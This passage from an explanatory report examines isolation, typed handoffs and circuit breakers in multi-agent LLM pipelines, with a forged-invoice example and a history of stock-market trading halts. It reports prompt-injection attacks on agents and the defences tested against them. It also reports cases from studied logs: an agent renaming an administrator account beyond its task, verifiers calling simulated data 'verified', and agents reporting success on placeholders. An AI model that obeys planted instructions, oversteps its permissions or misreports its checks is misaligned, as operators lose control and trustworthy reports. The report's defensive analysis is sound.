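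Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, combine such labels with the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work and calls tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the software checks each tool call based on where its data came from.

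*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES. One of its examples is a request to search three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar.

1. A tool fetches the emails. The software stores their text in variables, and the planning model sees only the variables' names.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain an invitation. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
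3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing its contents.

A malicious email could produce a false "yes" or a bogus meeting, but it could not make the planning model forward the mailbox to a stranger, because that model never reads the email. Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can hold. A yes or no holds one bit, a choice from a list holds somewhat more, and free text has no limit. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer, but not free text, to influence an important action.

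FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on.

The zero needs some qualification. The researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company has to guess where an attack will come from. They also excluded some attacks that the benchmark counted as successful, including ones that altered text without changing the agent's plan, though altered text alone can be a serious failure in a pipeline.

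The security checks also greatly reduced task completion. Without attacks or policy checks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its checks completed 52.5 per cent. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Results improved with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with the variables. All of these tests used single agents. In a pipeline, every handoff would also have to preserve the labels.

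### Typed fields and well-formed forgeries

A structured handoff replaces free text with a form. A schema defines the fields and what each may contain, and a program rejects any form that doesn't comply. If an amount field accepts only numbers, a planted sentence can't pass through it. Developers mostly have to design these forms themselves. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), many protocols for communication between agents, such as A2A, define only a minimal message structure and don't strictly specify how to use it.

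Chen and colleagues tested how well free text, structured forms and signed lists preserve a user's requirements when agents hand work to one another. An orchestrator read a request and briefed two workers, and a final agent merged their proposals into a decision. For a signed list, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a rule that a program could check. The program signed the list and later verified both the signature and the final decision. With the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut the share of attacked runs that ended in a violation from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent.

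The protection begins only when the program signs the list. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted one hostile line before that point, and violations rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b. In every violation, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. An additional filter blocked all the attacks, helped by word lists that the researchers had drawn from the attack templates, but it also refused 11 to 46 per cent of legitimate requests. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger systems. The weakness would remain, though, because a signature shows only who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since.

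The reading agent in the invoice pipeline is in the same position as that orchestrator. The fault enters when the agent turns a document into fields. If the agent signed its form, the signature would only confirm that the forger's account number was not changed on the way to the next agent.

### Must isolation stop the work?

Arguably, no form of isolation can solve the problem of cascading failures. A pipeline is useful because later agents act on earlier outputs, but those outputs also carry the faults. A boundary that stops every fault must therefore stop the outputs too, which leaves the later agents nothing to act on.

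Later steps in a pipeline don't always have to base decisions on earlier outputs, even when they have to carry those outputs forward. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data turn out to be. By their count, 95 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 56 per cent of its banking tasks are data-independent. Fixing the sequence helps less when the contents of the outputs matter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an agent that must email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Even with a fixed plan, planted text in the calendar can change what the email says, and the boss may act on it.

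The second premise holds only for some faults. Load can spread through shared services, where separate pools stop it without changing any text. Malicious instructions do travel in outputs, but they don't fit in a yes-or-no field. A false value, however, takes up no more room than the true one. A field that can hold any supplier's eight-digit account number must accept 100 million values, including the attacker's account number. *SPA* (2026) makes a similar point about data in general, that an attack needs no explicit instruction if the agent follows the user's plan but the transfer goes to an attacker's account number.

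Complete isolation would rule out some useful work. Noninterference, a strict security standard, requires that nothing an outsider observes depend on the user's private data. Dongol points out that a useful assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free hours would fail this standard. A monitor that denied every tool call would pass Dongol's own, weaker security test but complete no work. Any claim about a boundary's security should therefore include how many tasks the system completes.

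The argument doesn't fully apply to partial isolation. Typed fields and information-flow control can remove instructions and restrict which data may determine an action, but they leave false values in the fields a task needs. How much that matters depends on how many such fields there are and whether their values can come from a safer source.

### The forged invoice behind each boundary

The table applies each kind of isolation separately to the invoice pipeline.

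| Isolation | How the company applies it | What happens to the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Each agent has its own container, and only the payment agent can reach the bank | The account number passes as ordinary data, and the forger receives the money |
| Authority | Each agent has only the permissions its job requires | The records agent's job includes saving account details, so it saves the forger's |
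| Context and memory | Each invoice gets a fresh context | The small print can't affect other invoices directly, but the supplier's record stays wrong |
| Information flow | Text from invoices counts as untrusted, and the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers | The payment stops, and so does any payment that follows a genuine change of bank |
| Structured handoff | The account field accepts eight digits and nothing else | The planted sentence can't pass, but the forger's number can |

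The schema check does not catch the forger's account number because it tests only the format, which is correct. Check digits would not help either, because they catch typing errors and the forger's number belongs to a real account.

Information-flow control is the only one of the five that stops the payment, but it works only if the number's label is stored with it, which is easy to get wrong. The records agent saves the number in a database, and the payment agent reads it there later. If the database has no place for the label, the untrusted number will appear trusted when the payment agent reads it. FIDES avoids this in principle by labelling whatever a tool writes according to the data it was based on. An ordinary supplier database would need an extra field for the label, and every program that copies records would have to copy that field too.

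The company could also remove the account number from the handoff. The reading agent would pass on a supplier's reference number from a fixed list, and an ordinary program would look up the account in a record that no agent can change. A request to change banks would go to an employee, who would call the supplier at the number already on file. The forger's account number then could not reach the payment agent. The company would give up automation only for bank changes, which are infrequent.

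This works because most invoices need no new account number. But a pipeline that summarises news or investigates software faults takes nearly all its useful content from outside, and nobody can list the acceptable values in advance.

### Separate agents on one model

Isolation is most useful when the compartments fail independently. Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots, however well the company separates them. Using different models helps less than one might hope.

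*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using data from two public rankings. In one, which covered 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. An engineer can't tell from these figures alone how often a second model will miss the first one's mistake, because that also depends on how often both are wrong about the same question.

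Models from the same developer agreed more, as did models with the same underlying design. In the larger ranking, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement and a shared design about 8. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. A company that picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

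Voting among models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent and the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Some of the shortfall against the best model probably comes from weaker models outvoting it.

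Shared errors also make reviewers less effective. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

All of this concerns questions of knowledge, and models may share more or fewer errors when they read documents. That hardly matters for the forged invoice, because fifteen different models that read it accurately would all report the forger's account number. Their agreement would show only that the number is printed there. Telephoning the supplier is a better check because the answer doesn't come from the invoice.

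## Circuit breakers in software and what would trip them between agents

A circuit breaker cuts a link only when a signal points to trouble, whereas an isolation boundary is always in place. A company can therefore use breakers to keep links that a permanent boundary would have to close, provided the signal appears in time. In ordinary software the signal usually does, because the failures that engineers built breakers for are easy to measure.

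### Slow services and multiplying retries

A service that answers slowly can do more damage than one that has crashed, because each call waiting for an answer occupies a thread, one of a limited number of workers inside the calling program. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a program with 1,000 threads that receives 1,000 requests per second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy at any time. If 5 per cent of the requests stop completing and each holds its thread until a deadline of 100 seconds, those 50 requests per second would need 5,000 threads. The program could then serve only about a fifth of its traffic.

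Retries help when a fault is brief, but they can make an overload worse because each one adds work. Google describes a request that passes through three layers of software on its way to a database. If each layer retries up to three times, it makes up to four attempts in all, so one click by a user can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a database that is already failing under its load.

The overload can also outlast its cause. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 doesn't help, because most of the servers are already down. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

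Google recommends limiting the retries for each request and asking whether a given layer needs to retry at all. A retry budget also caps retries across a whole program, for example at 60 a minute, and once the program reaches the cap, it stops retrying failed requests. Exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failure, such as from one second to two, four and eight. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

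A pipeline of agents can have the same layers. If the orchestrator, the payment agent and the software that contacts the bank each make four attempts, one payment order can reach the bank 64 times. Ordinary programs make retries safe by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiver can recognise a duplicate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this can fail with a language model, which writes its request anew each time. The second version may differ from the first, so a key derived from the first may not match it. If the bank made the payment but its reply got lost, a retry could then pay the supplier twice. The company can avoid this by having an ordinary program resend the original request.

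Backoff spaces out the calls to a failing service without ending them. Microsoft (2026) therefore recommends combining it with a circuit breaker.

### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker is a small program that intercepts every call to a service. The names of its states come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current. While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and records whether they succeed. When failures reach a threshold, it opens and rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and admits a few trial calls. If those calls succeed, it closes, and otherwise it reopens.

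resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the manual for a Java library, lists the parameters a developer can set. The window is the set of recent calls that the breaker considers, by default the last 100. The minimum volume is the number of calls it needs before it calculates a failure rate, also 100. The threshold is a failure rate of 50 per cent, the wait is 60 seconds, and the number of trial calls is 10. The breaker can also open when too many calls are slow, which catches a struggling service before it stops answering.

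Suppose the matching agent in the invoice pipeline looks up one purchase order every 30 seconds, and its breaker has a window and minimum volume of 10 calls, a threshold of 50 per cent, a wait of 100 seconds and three trial calls.

| Lookup | Result | Failures counted | Breaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | All succeed except 7 | Too few calls for a rate | Closed |
| 9 and 10 | Both fail | 3 of the last 10 | Closed |
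| 11 | Fails | 4 of the last 10 | Closed |
| 12 | Fails | 5 of the last 10 | Open |
| 13 to 15 | Rejected without reaching the database | None | Open |
| 16 | Succeeds | 0 of 1 trial | Half-open |
| 17 | Fails | 1 of 2 trials | Half-open |
| 18 | Succeeds | 1 of 3 trials | Closed |

Other designs would end this sequence differently. resilience4j waits for all the trial calls and applies the ordinary threshold to them, so the breaker would close because one failure in three is below 50 per cent. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a single failed trial reopens the breaker, so lookup 17 would have started another wait. Microsoft also suggests recording rejected requests and replaying them later, which would suit lookups 13 to 15 because those invoices still need processing.

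The default settings would hardly protect this pipeline. At 120 lookups an hour, resilience4j's breaker needs 50 minutes of traffic before it can open. If the database then failed completely, another 25 minutes would pass before half the calls in its window were failures. A 2025 tuning guide from Microsoft lists a default minimum of 100 calls within 30 seconds. The pipeline makes one call in that time, so a breaker with that setting would never open.

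With suitable settings, breakers work for agents wherever they work for other programs. For example, a tool that is down produces the errors that a breaker counts. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools its own three-state breaker and routes work around any tool whose breaker is open.

### Timeouts, filters and kill switches

A timeout limits how long a program waits for one call, but the program may wait just as long for the next one. A circuit breaker can prevent these repeated waits, though it still needs a sensible timeout because it can't count a hanging call as a failure until the call times out.

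A circuit breaker responds to a component's recent record and, once open, blocks good and bad messages alike, unlike a content filter, which passes or blocks each message based on its contents.

Many breakers include a kill switch, which lets a person decide to stop the system. For example, resilience4j has a forced-open state that rejects every call until somebody changes it, and Microsoft recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time varies a lot. A person can react to problems that no threshold covers, such as a complaint from an unpaid supplier, but has to learn of them first.

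Two unrelated controls are also called circuit breakers. One is the trading halt in financial markets. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) describes the other, a training method that makes a model divert the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so that it fails to complete the output. Unlike a software circuit breaker, this method changes the model itself and involves no failure count, wait or trial calls.

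### A success code for a wrong answer

The main objection to putting breakers between agents is that a breaker counts errors and a misled agent doesn't report any. By default, resilience4j counts a call as failed only if it raises an exception, which is how a program signals that something went wrong. When the reading agent passes on the forger's account number, it promptly returns a complete form with a success code. The next agent is unlikely to object, because agents typically accept flawed input as a valid premise where a human colleague might question it, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

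Wang and colleagues looked for missed warnings in the logs of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68 runs. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of all runs, and no response fully removed the faulty information. These figures are rough because the language model Claude annotated the logs, and the researchers mention checking only 11 cases by hand. In the runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label 59 per cent of the time.

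The surrounding software can even turn a reported error into an answer. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents with an orchestrator, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and returned an error code. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a plain text search, so identifying them didn't depend on Claude's judgement. A breaker on the link to the model provider would have counted the errors, but one that monitored only final answers would have counted those 25 runs as successes.

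The objection holds for the usual signal, but a breaker can use others. In Microsoft's tuning guide, the developer defines what counts as a failure, and the definition can cover results as well as exceptions. A breaker can therefore count any failure a program can recognise.

### Signals that a program could count

The easiest trip signal to measure is the share of handoffs that fail a schema check. A sudden rise could mean that a model update has gone wrong or that an agent's context has become garbled. But the check passes anything in the right format, including a forged eight-digit number. Wang and colleagues also found agents that filled in placeholders, such as a file path named "path_to_local_copy", and tools that accepted them and reported success.

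Requests outside an agent's permissions should be rare in a healthy pipeline, so a breaker could open after one or two. If the matching agent requests the payment tool, something has probably gone wrong. But an agent with broad permissions can do harm without exceeding them. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed the administrator account it was logged in to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different coworker and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

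The agent's login let it edit user accounts, although its task gave it no authority to do so. A breaker could have caught the edit only if somebody had written down what the task permitted. Wang and colleagues judged that such task contracts would have covered 67 per cent of the failures they studied. A contract would not stop the records agent in the invoice pipeline, because saving new account details is part of its task.

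A breaker could also count disagreements between an agent and a verifier, a program or second model that checks the agent's output. Wang and colleagues estimated from old logs that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored would have covered 74 per cent of the failures, more than any other control they considered. Nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. The checks that did take place were much less reliable, and in 44 of the runs an agent verified something incorrectly. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

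The errors a verifier misses depend on what it can read. If it reads only the forged invoice, it will confirm the reading agent's output. If it also reads the supplier's old record, it will detect the change of account, but it will also flag every genuine change of bank.

Repeated handoffs are easy to count and point to a common kind of fault. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted problems reported by users of open-source projects. The largest category, with 22 per cent of the reports, was orchestration and execution, and its most common problems involved coordination and handoffs. The category also includes runs that continue after they should have ended. A cap on handoffs per task would catch many such loops, but it would miss the forged invoice, which passes through four handoffs, the same number as a genuine one.

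A system can detect a loop without ending it. Magentic-One's orchestrator detected many of its loops and made new plans, but these changed the next action and kept the false assumption behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form. A breaker that stopped the task would have ended the loop, though without producing an answer.

Unusual token use, tool calls or payments can reveal a loop or a flood of sub-tasks, but not an error that takes no more processing or money than correct work. The forged invoice takes the same processing as any other, and the amount paid is what the company really owed. A hard but legitimate task may also look like a runaway one.

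The forgery would trigger only one of these signals, disagreement with a verifier that has the old account number. Detectors such as the one by Venkatesh and colleagues also try to trace a fault to its origin, which is more ambitious than counting failures on one link.

### Ten needless stops a day

A detector that judges text will sometimes flag a good message. Suppose it checks 1,000 messages a day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. If every flag opens the breaker, the pipeline stops needlessly about 10 times a day. If two messages a day are faulty and the detector catches both, about 10 of its 12 daily alarms are false, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

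The invoice pipeline carries more messages than that, with 120 invoices an hour and four handoffs for each, or 3,840 handoffs in an eight-hour day. If 1 per cent of those handoffs triggered a needless stop, there would be about 38 a day, or one every 12 to 13 minutes. Even 1 per cent may be optimistic for some detectors, because the filter Chen and colleagues added to their signed lists refused at least 11 per cent of legitimate requests.

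Ordinary breakers avoid most needless stops by waiting for several failures. Suppose that the breaker takes messages in groups of ten and opens only if the detector flags at least two in the same group. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of two or more false flags in a group is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.004.

With 100 groups a day, that comes to about three needless stops a week instead of 70. The real number could be higher because mistakes tend to cluster, for example when one supplier changes its invoice layout.

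Under this rule, a single forged form raises only one flag, so it passes if nothing else in its group looks suspicious. A threshold suits faults that show up as a rising failure rate. When a single message can do the harm, it makes more sense to hold the flagged message for a person to examine and let the others continue. Examining ten messages a day is manageable, but shutting down the whole pipeline that often may be too disruptive.

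### When to resume, and how an attacker can force a stop

An overloaded database often recovers once the calls stop, so a timer is a reasonable way to decide when to try again. But waiting doesn't correct a misled agent. The forger's account number, for example, is still in the supplier's record when the breaker becomes half-open.

Undoing the agent's own recent steps is often not enough, either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to the point before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. A breaker between agents therefore needs to stay open until there is evidence of a repair.

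One successful trial call is weak evidence when an agent errs only some of the time. An agent that gets one task in ten wrong will pass a single trial 90 per cent of the time and ten trials in a row 35 per cent of the time. The chance that it passes every trial drops below 5 per cent only after 29 trials. For an agent that gets one task in 100 wrong, this takes about 300 trials.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* restores traffic to a recovered tool gradually, over several successful calls, to avoid overwhelming it. A gradual return would also limit the harm from an agent that resumes too early, but someone still has to know whether each trial result is right. The company could test the reading agent on old invoices with known answers, including a few with planted instructions, much as Microsoft suggests testing a service with a special health check. This would show whether the agent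 still follows planted instructions, but not whether its earlier mistakes remain in the supplier records.

A breaker also gives an attacker a way to stop the pipeline. Somebody who sends enough malformed invoices can push the failure rate over the threshold and halt payments to every supplier. If one failed trial call reopens the breaker, a single bad invoice among the trial calls can prolong the halt. A separate breaker for each supplier would limit the damage. Microsoft gives similar advice for services that depend on several independent providers, because a shared breaker can block access to the healthy ones.

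An attacker might gain more by tripping the breaker in front of a verifier. Microsoft notes that an application may respond to an open breaker with a default value or an alternative operation. If the pipeline's default is to carry on without the verifier, an attacker who overloads the verifier can get payments through unchecked. For a protected action, the pipeline should wait by default.

### A layer that screens every claim

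Xie and colleagues built and tested a control that combines a verifier, capped retries and a final breaker. It sits between the agents and intercepts each message. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into individual claims, and a smaller language model compares each claim with those the control has already confirmed.

A claim that follows from the confirmed ones is green and may pass. A claim that contradicts them is red. The layer then holds back the whole message and returns the red claims to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. Any other claim is uncertain, or yellow, and the layer's mode determines what happens to it. Speed mode forwards yellow claims with a warning tag. Balanced mode checks the ones that come from influential agents, such as the hub of a star-shaped network. Strict mode checks every yellow claim against outside evidence, using a knowledge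 base that the researchers built and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Xie and colleagues cap the number of rewrites but don't state the limit. After that, what they call a circuit breaker drops the claims that are still red and forwards the yellow ones with a high-risk tag. It has no failure rate, waiting period or trial calls, so it is closer to a retry limit than to a three-state breaker. It also prioritizes keeping the work moving, since a claim that nobody can verify still reaches the next agent.

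The researchers tested the layer on one chain, one star and one mesh, using the same three wordings of a planted claim as in their attack experiments. They ran each combination of framework, wording and defence 120 times. For comparison, they tested three simpler defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own output before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks which agent hands over to which and rejects routes that its rules don't allow.

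| Defence | Runs without the false claim in the final product | Runs that were also usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
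| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard look fairly effective at keeping out the false claim, but most of the runs they kept free of it produced nothing usable. The screening layer does much better, probably because it can remove one claim and let the rest of the message through.

Xie and colleagues report that the defence prevented infection in at least 89 per cent of runs. That figure is the average for the weakest mode, and it includes plainly worded claims, which rarely succeed even without a defence. For the two persuasive wordings alone, the averages calculated from the paper's results are 86 per cent for Speed, 90 for Balanced and 93 for Strict. The lowest single result was 58 per cent, for Speed mode in the star framework LangGraph when the claim was presented as company policy. When the claim was presented as a security notice in LangGraph,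 all three modes scored 77 per cent, so the additional checks did not improve the result.

With its additional checks, Strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens per usable run as Speed mode and raises the share of uninfected runs by five percentage points. In a separate test without any defence, a run took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds.

That separate test also measured what each part of the layer contributes. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, it had almost no effect, with 3 per cent of runs staying free of infection, compared with 2 per cent with no defence. The detection-only runs still used about 35,000 tokens each. Wang and colleagues found much the same in their logs, where agents flagged errors and then carried on with them.

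Xie and colleagues do not report how often the layer blocked a correct claim. The small gap between uninfected and usable runs suggests that needless blocks seldom ruined a run, though they may have caused some of the delay. The layer can also confirm a claim that the evidence doesn't support. On human-labelled examples, the small model did this with 2.3 per cent of unsupported claims, compared with 20.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Such a mistake could have lasting effects, because the layer would then treat correct claims that contradict the false one as red.

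The attacker is fairly weak and, as in the earlier experiments, can insert only one message. He knows how the agents are connected, but he can't alter tools, run code or adapt to the defence. Xie and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. The tasks also favour the layer because they cover mathematics, general knowledge and data analysis, where a knowledge base can settle many claims. An attacker who knew about the layer could choose a claim that no available source can check.

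The forger's account number may well be such a claim. If the layer has already confirmed the supplier's old account, it marks the new number red because the two conflict, as it would if the supplier had really changed banks. Otherwise, it marks the new number yellow. Speed mode then forwards the number with a warning tag, and so does Strict mode unless its knowledge base covers the supplier's bank details. The payment still goes to the forger unless the records agent's software refuses to save tagged values.

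## Trading halts and how far the comparison with agents holds

A software circuit breaker acts on one link at a time, whereas a trading halt can stop a whole financial market at once. Exchanges impose these halts under rules published beforehand. US exchanges have had them since 1988, so there is a record of when they helped and when they didn't. Some researchers want similar halts for markets in which AI agents deal with one another.

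### From the 1987 crash to the present thresholds

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent, and parts of the market broke down without anyone deciding to halt them. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned, coordinated halts would be far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) quotes the phrase in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), which also traces how the thresholds for halting trading have changed.

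| Rules from | Index | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 or 400 points, then 12% and 19% | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 or 550 points, then 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% or 30% | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the fall and the time |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes for the first two, the rest of the day for the third |

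The Dow first reached a halt threshold on 27 October 1997. By 2:36 p.m. it had fallen 350 points, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt ended the trading day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, later objected that 350 points was a fall of only 4.54 per cent, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also saw little sign that the market had been running out of buyers. A threshold in points becomes stricter as the index rises, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages.

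Under the present rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day whenever it happens. These rules began as a pilot in 2012 and became permanent in 2022.

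### Price bands and limits at the broker

A single share can collapse while the index hardly moves, so the exchanges also limit each share to a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5 per cent band, a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The width of the band depends on the share and its price, and for many shares it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

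SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies earlier, before an order leaves the broker. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises what it requires. A broker must set limits in advance on the credit or capital it will put at risk, for each customer and for the whole firm, and have controls that systematically block orders beyond those limits. The controls must also block orders with a clearly wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

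### A five-second pause in the flash crash

None of the market-wide thresholds stopped the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell about 9 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent then needed to halt trading. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

The fall began in E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. A fund manager was using a program to sell a large number of them, worth $4 billion according to the journalist Drum (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then sold them on. Their selling added to the volume, so the fund manager's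 program sold faster. For the last minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts among themselves because few other buyers were left.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the safeguard responds to stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. If executing them would push the price outside a permitted range and set off a cascade of further sales, the market pauses before the trades happen. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on CME's behalf, said trading reopened at 1056.75 and the price rose to 1097 within three minutes.

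CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, but it has an interest in saying so. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC (2010), also date the rebound to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single episode can't show what prices would have done without it. The pause did not remove the cause, since the fund manager's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If the pause helped, it gave buyers time to arrive. An advisory committee later concluded that the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

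The pause also covered only the futures, so trading in individual shares continued. About 14 per cent of securities fell much further than the market as a whole, some to one cent. Regulators responded by introducing pauses for single stocks, which the price bands later replaced, and by lowering the market-wide thresholds in 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, resembles a runaway agent pipeline more closely than the flash crash does. Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the exchanges, much as an orchestrator splits a task. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. That server still held old code that no longer counted how many shares Knight had already bought or sold for a customer.

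When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending small orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

A market-wide halt could not have helped, because the router was buying some shares and selling others, and the harm did not depend on a fall in the index. Knight did have a suitable $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained positions, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The account's positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in roughly one second.

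Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but they were not marked as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the router malfunctioned, engineers tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

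### Whether halts calm a market or hurry the sellers

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell as well. This is called the magnet effect, and it should be strongest when the threshold is close and the halt will be long, since both make waiting more costly. But a trader who expects the halt to bring in buyers has less reason to sell in a hurry. It is hard to tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, because that depends on what traders believe will happen after trading reopens.

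China's experience is the usual evidence for the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closing for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the mechanism from 8 January. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who failed to sell soon after the first halt risked having to wait until the next day.

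The NYSE quotes a US advisory subcommittee that cited evidence of this kind from China in 2016 and proposed raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 per cent. Similar worries followed the US halts of 1997, when the thresholds were also close together and the second halt ended trading for the day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*, the exchanges raised the thresholds in 1998 partly out of concern that early halts might start a panic.

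The best evidence on the other side comes from March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic led to four market-wide halts in the United States within eight trading days, all at the 7 per cent threshold.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
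| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

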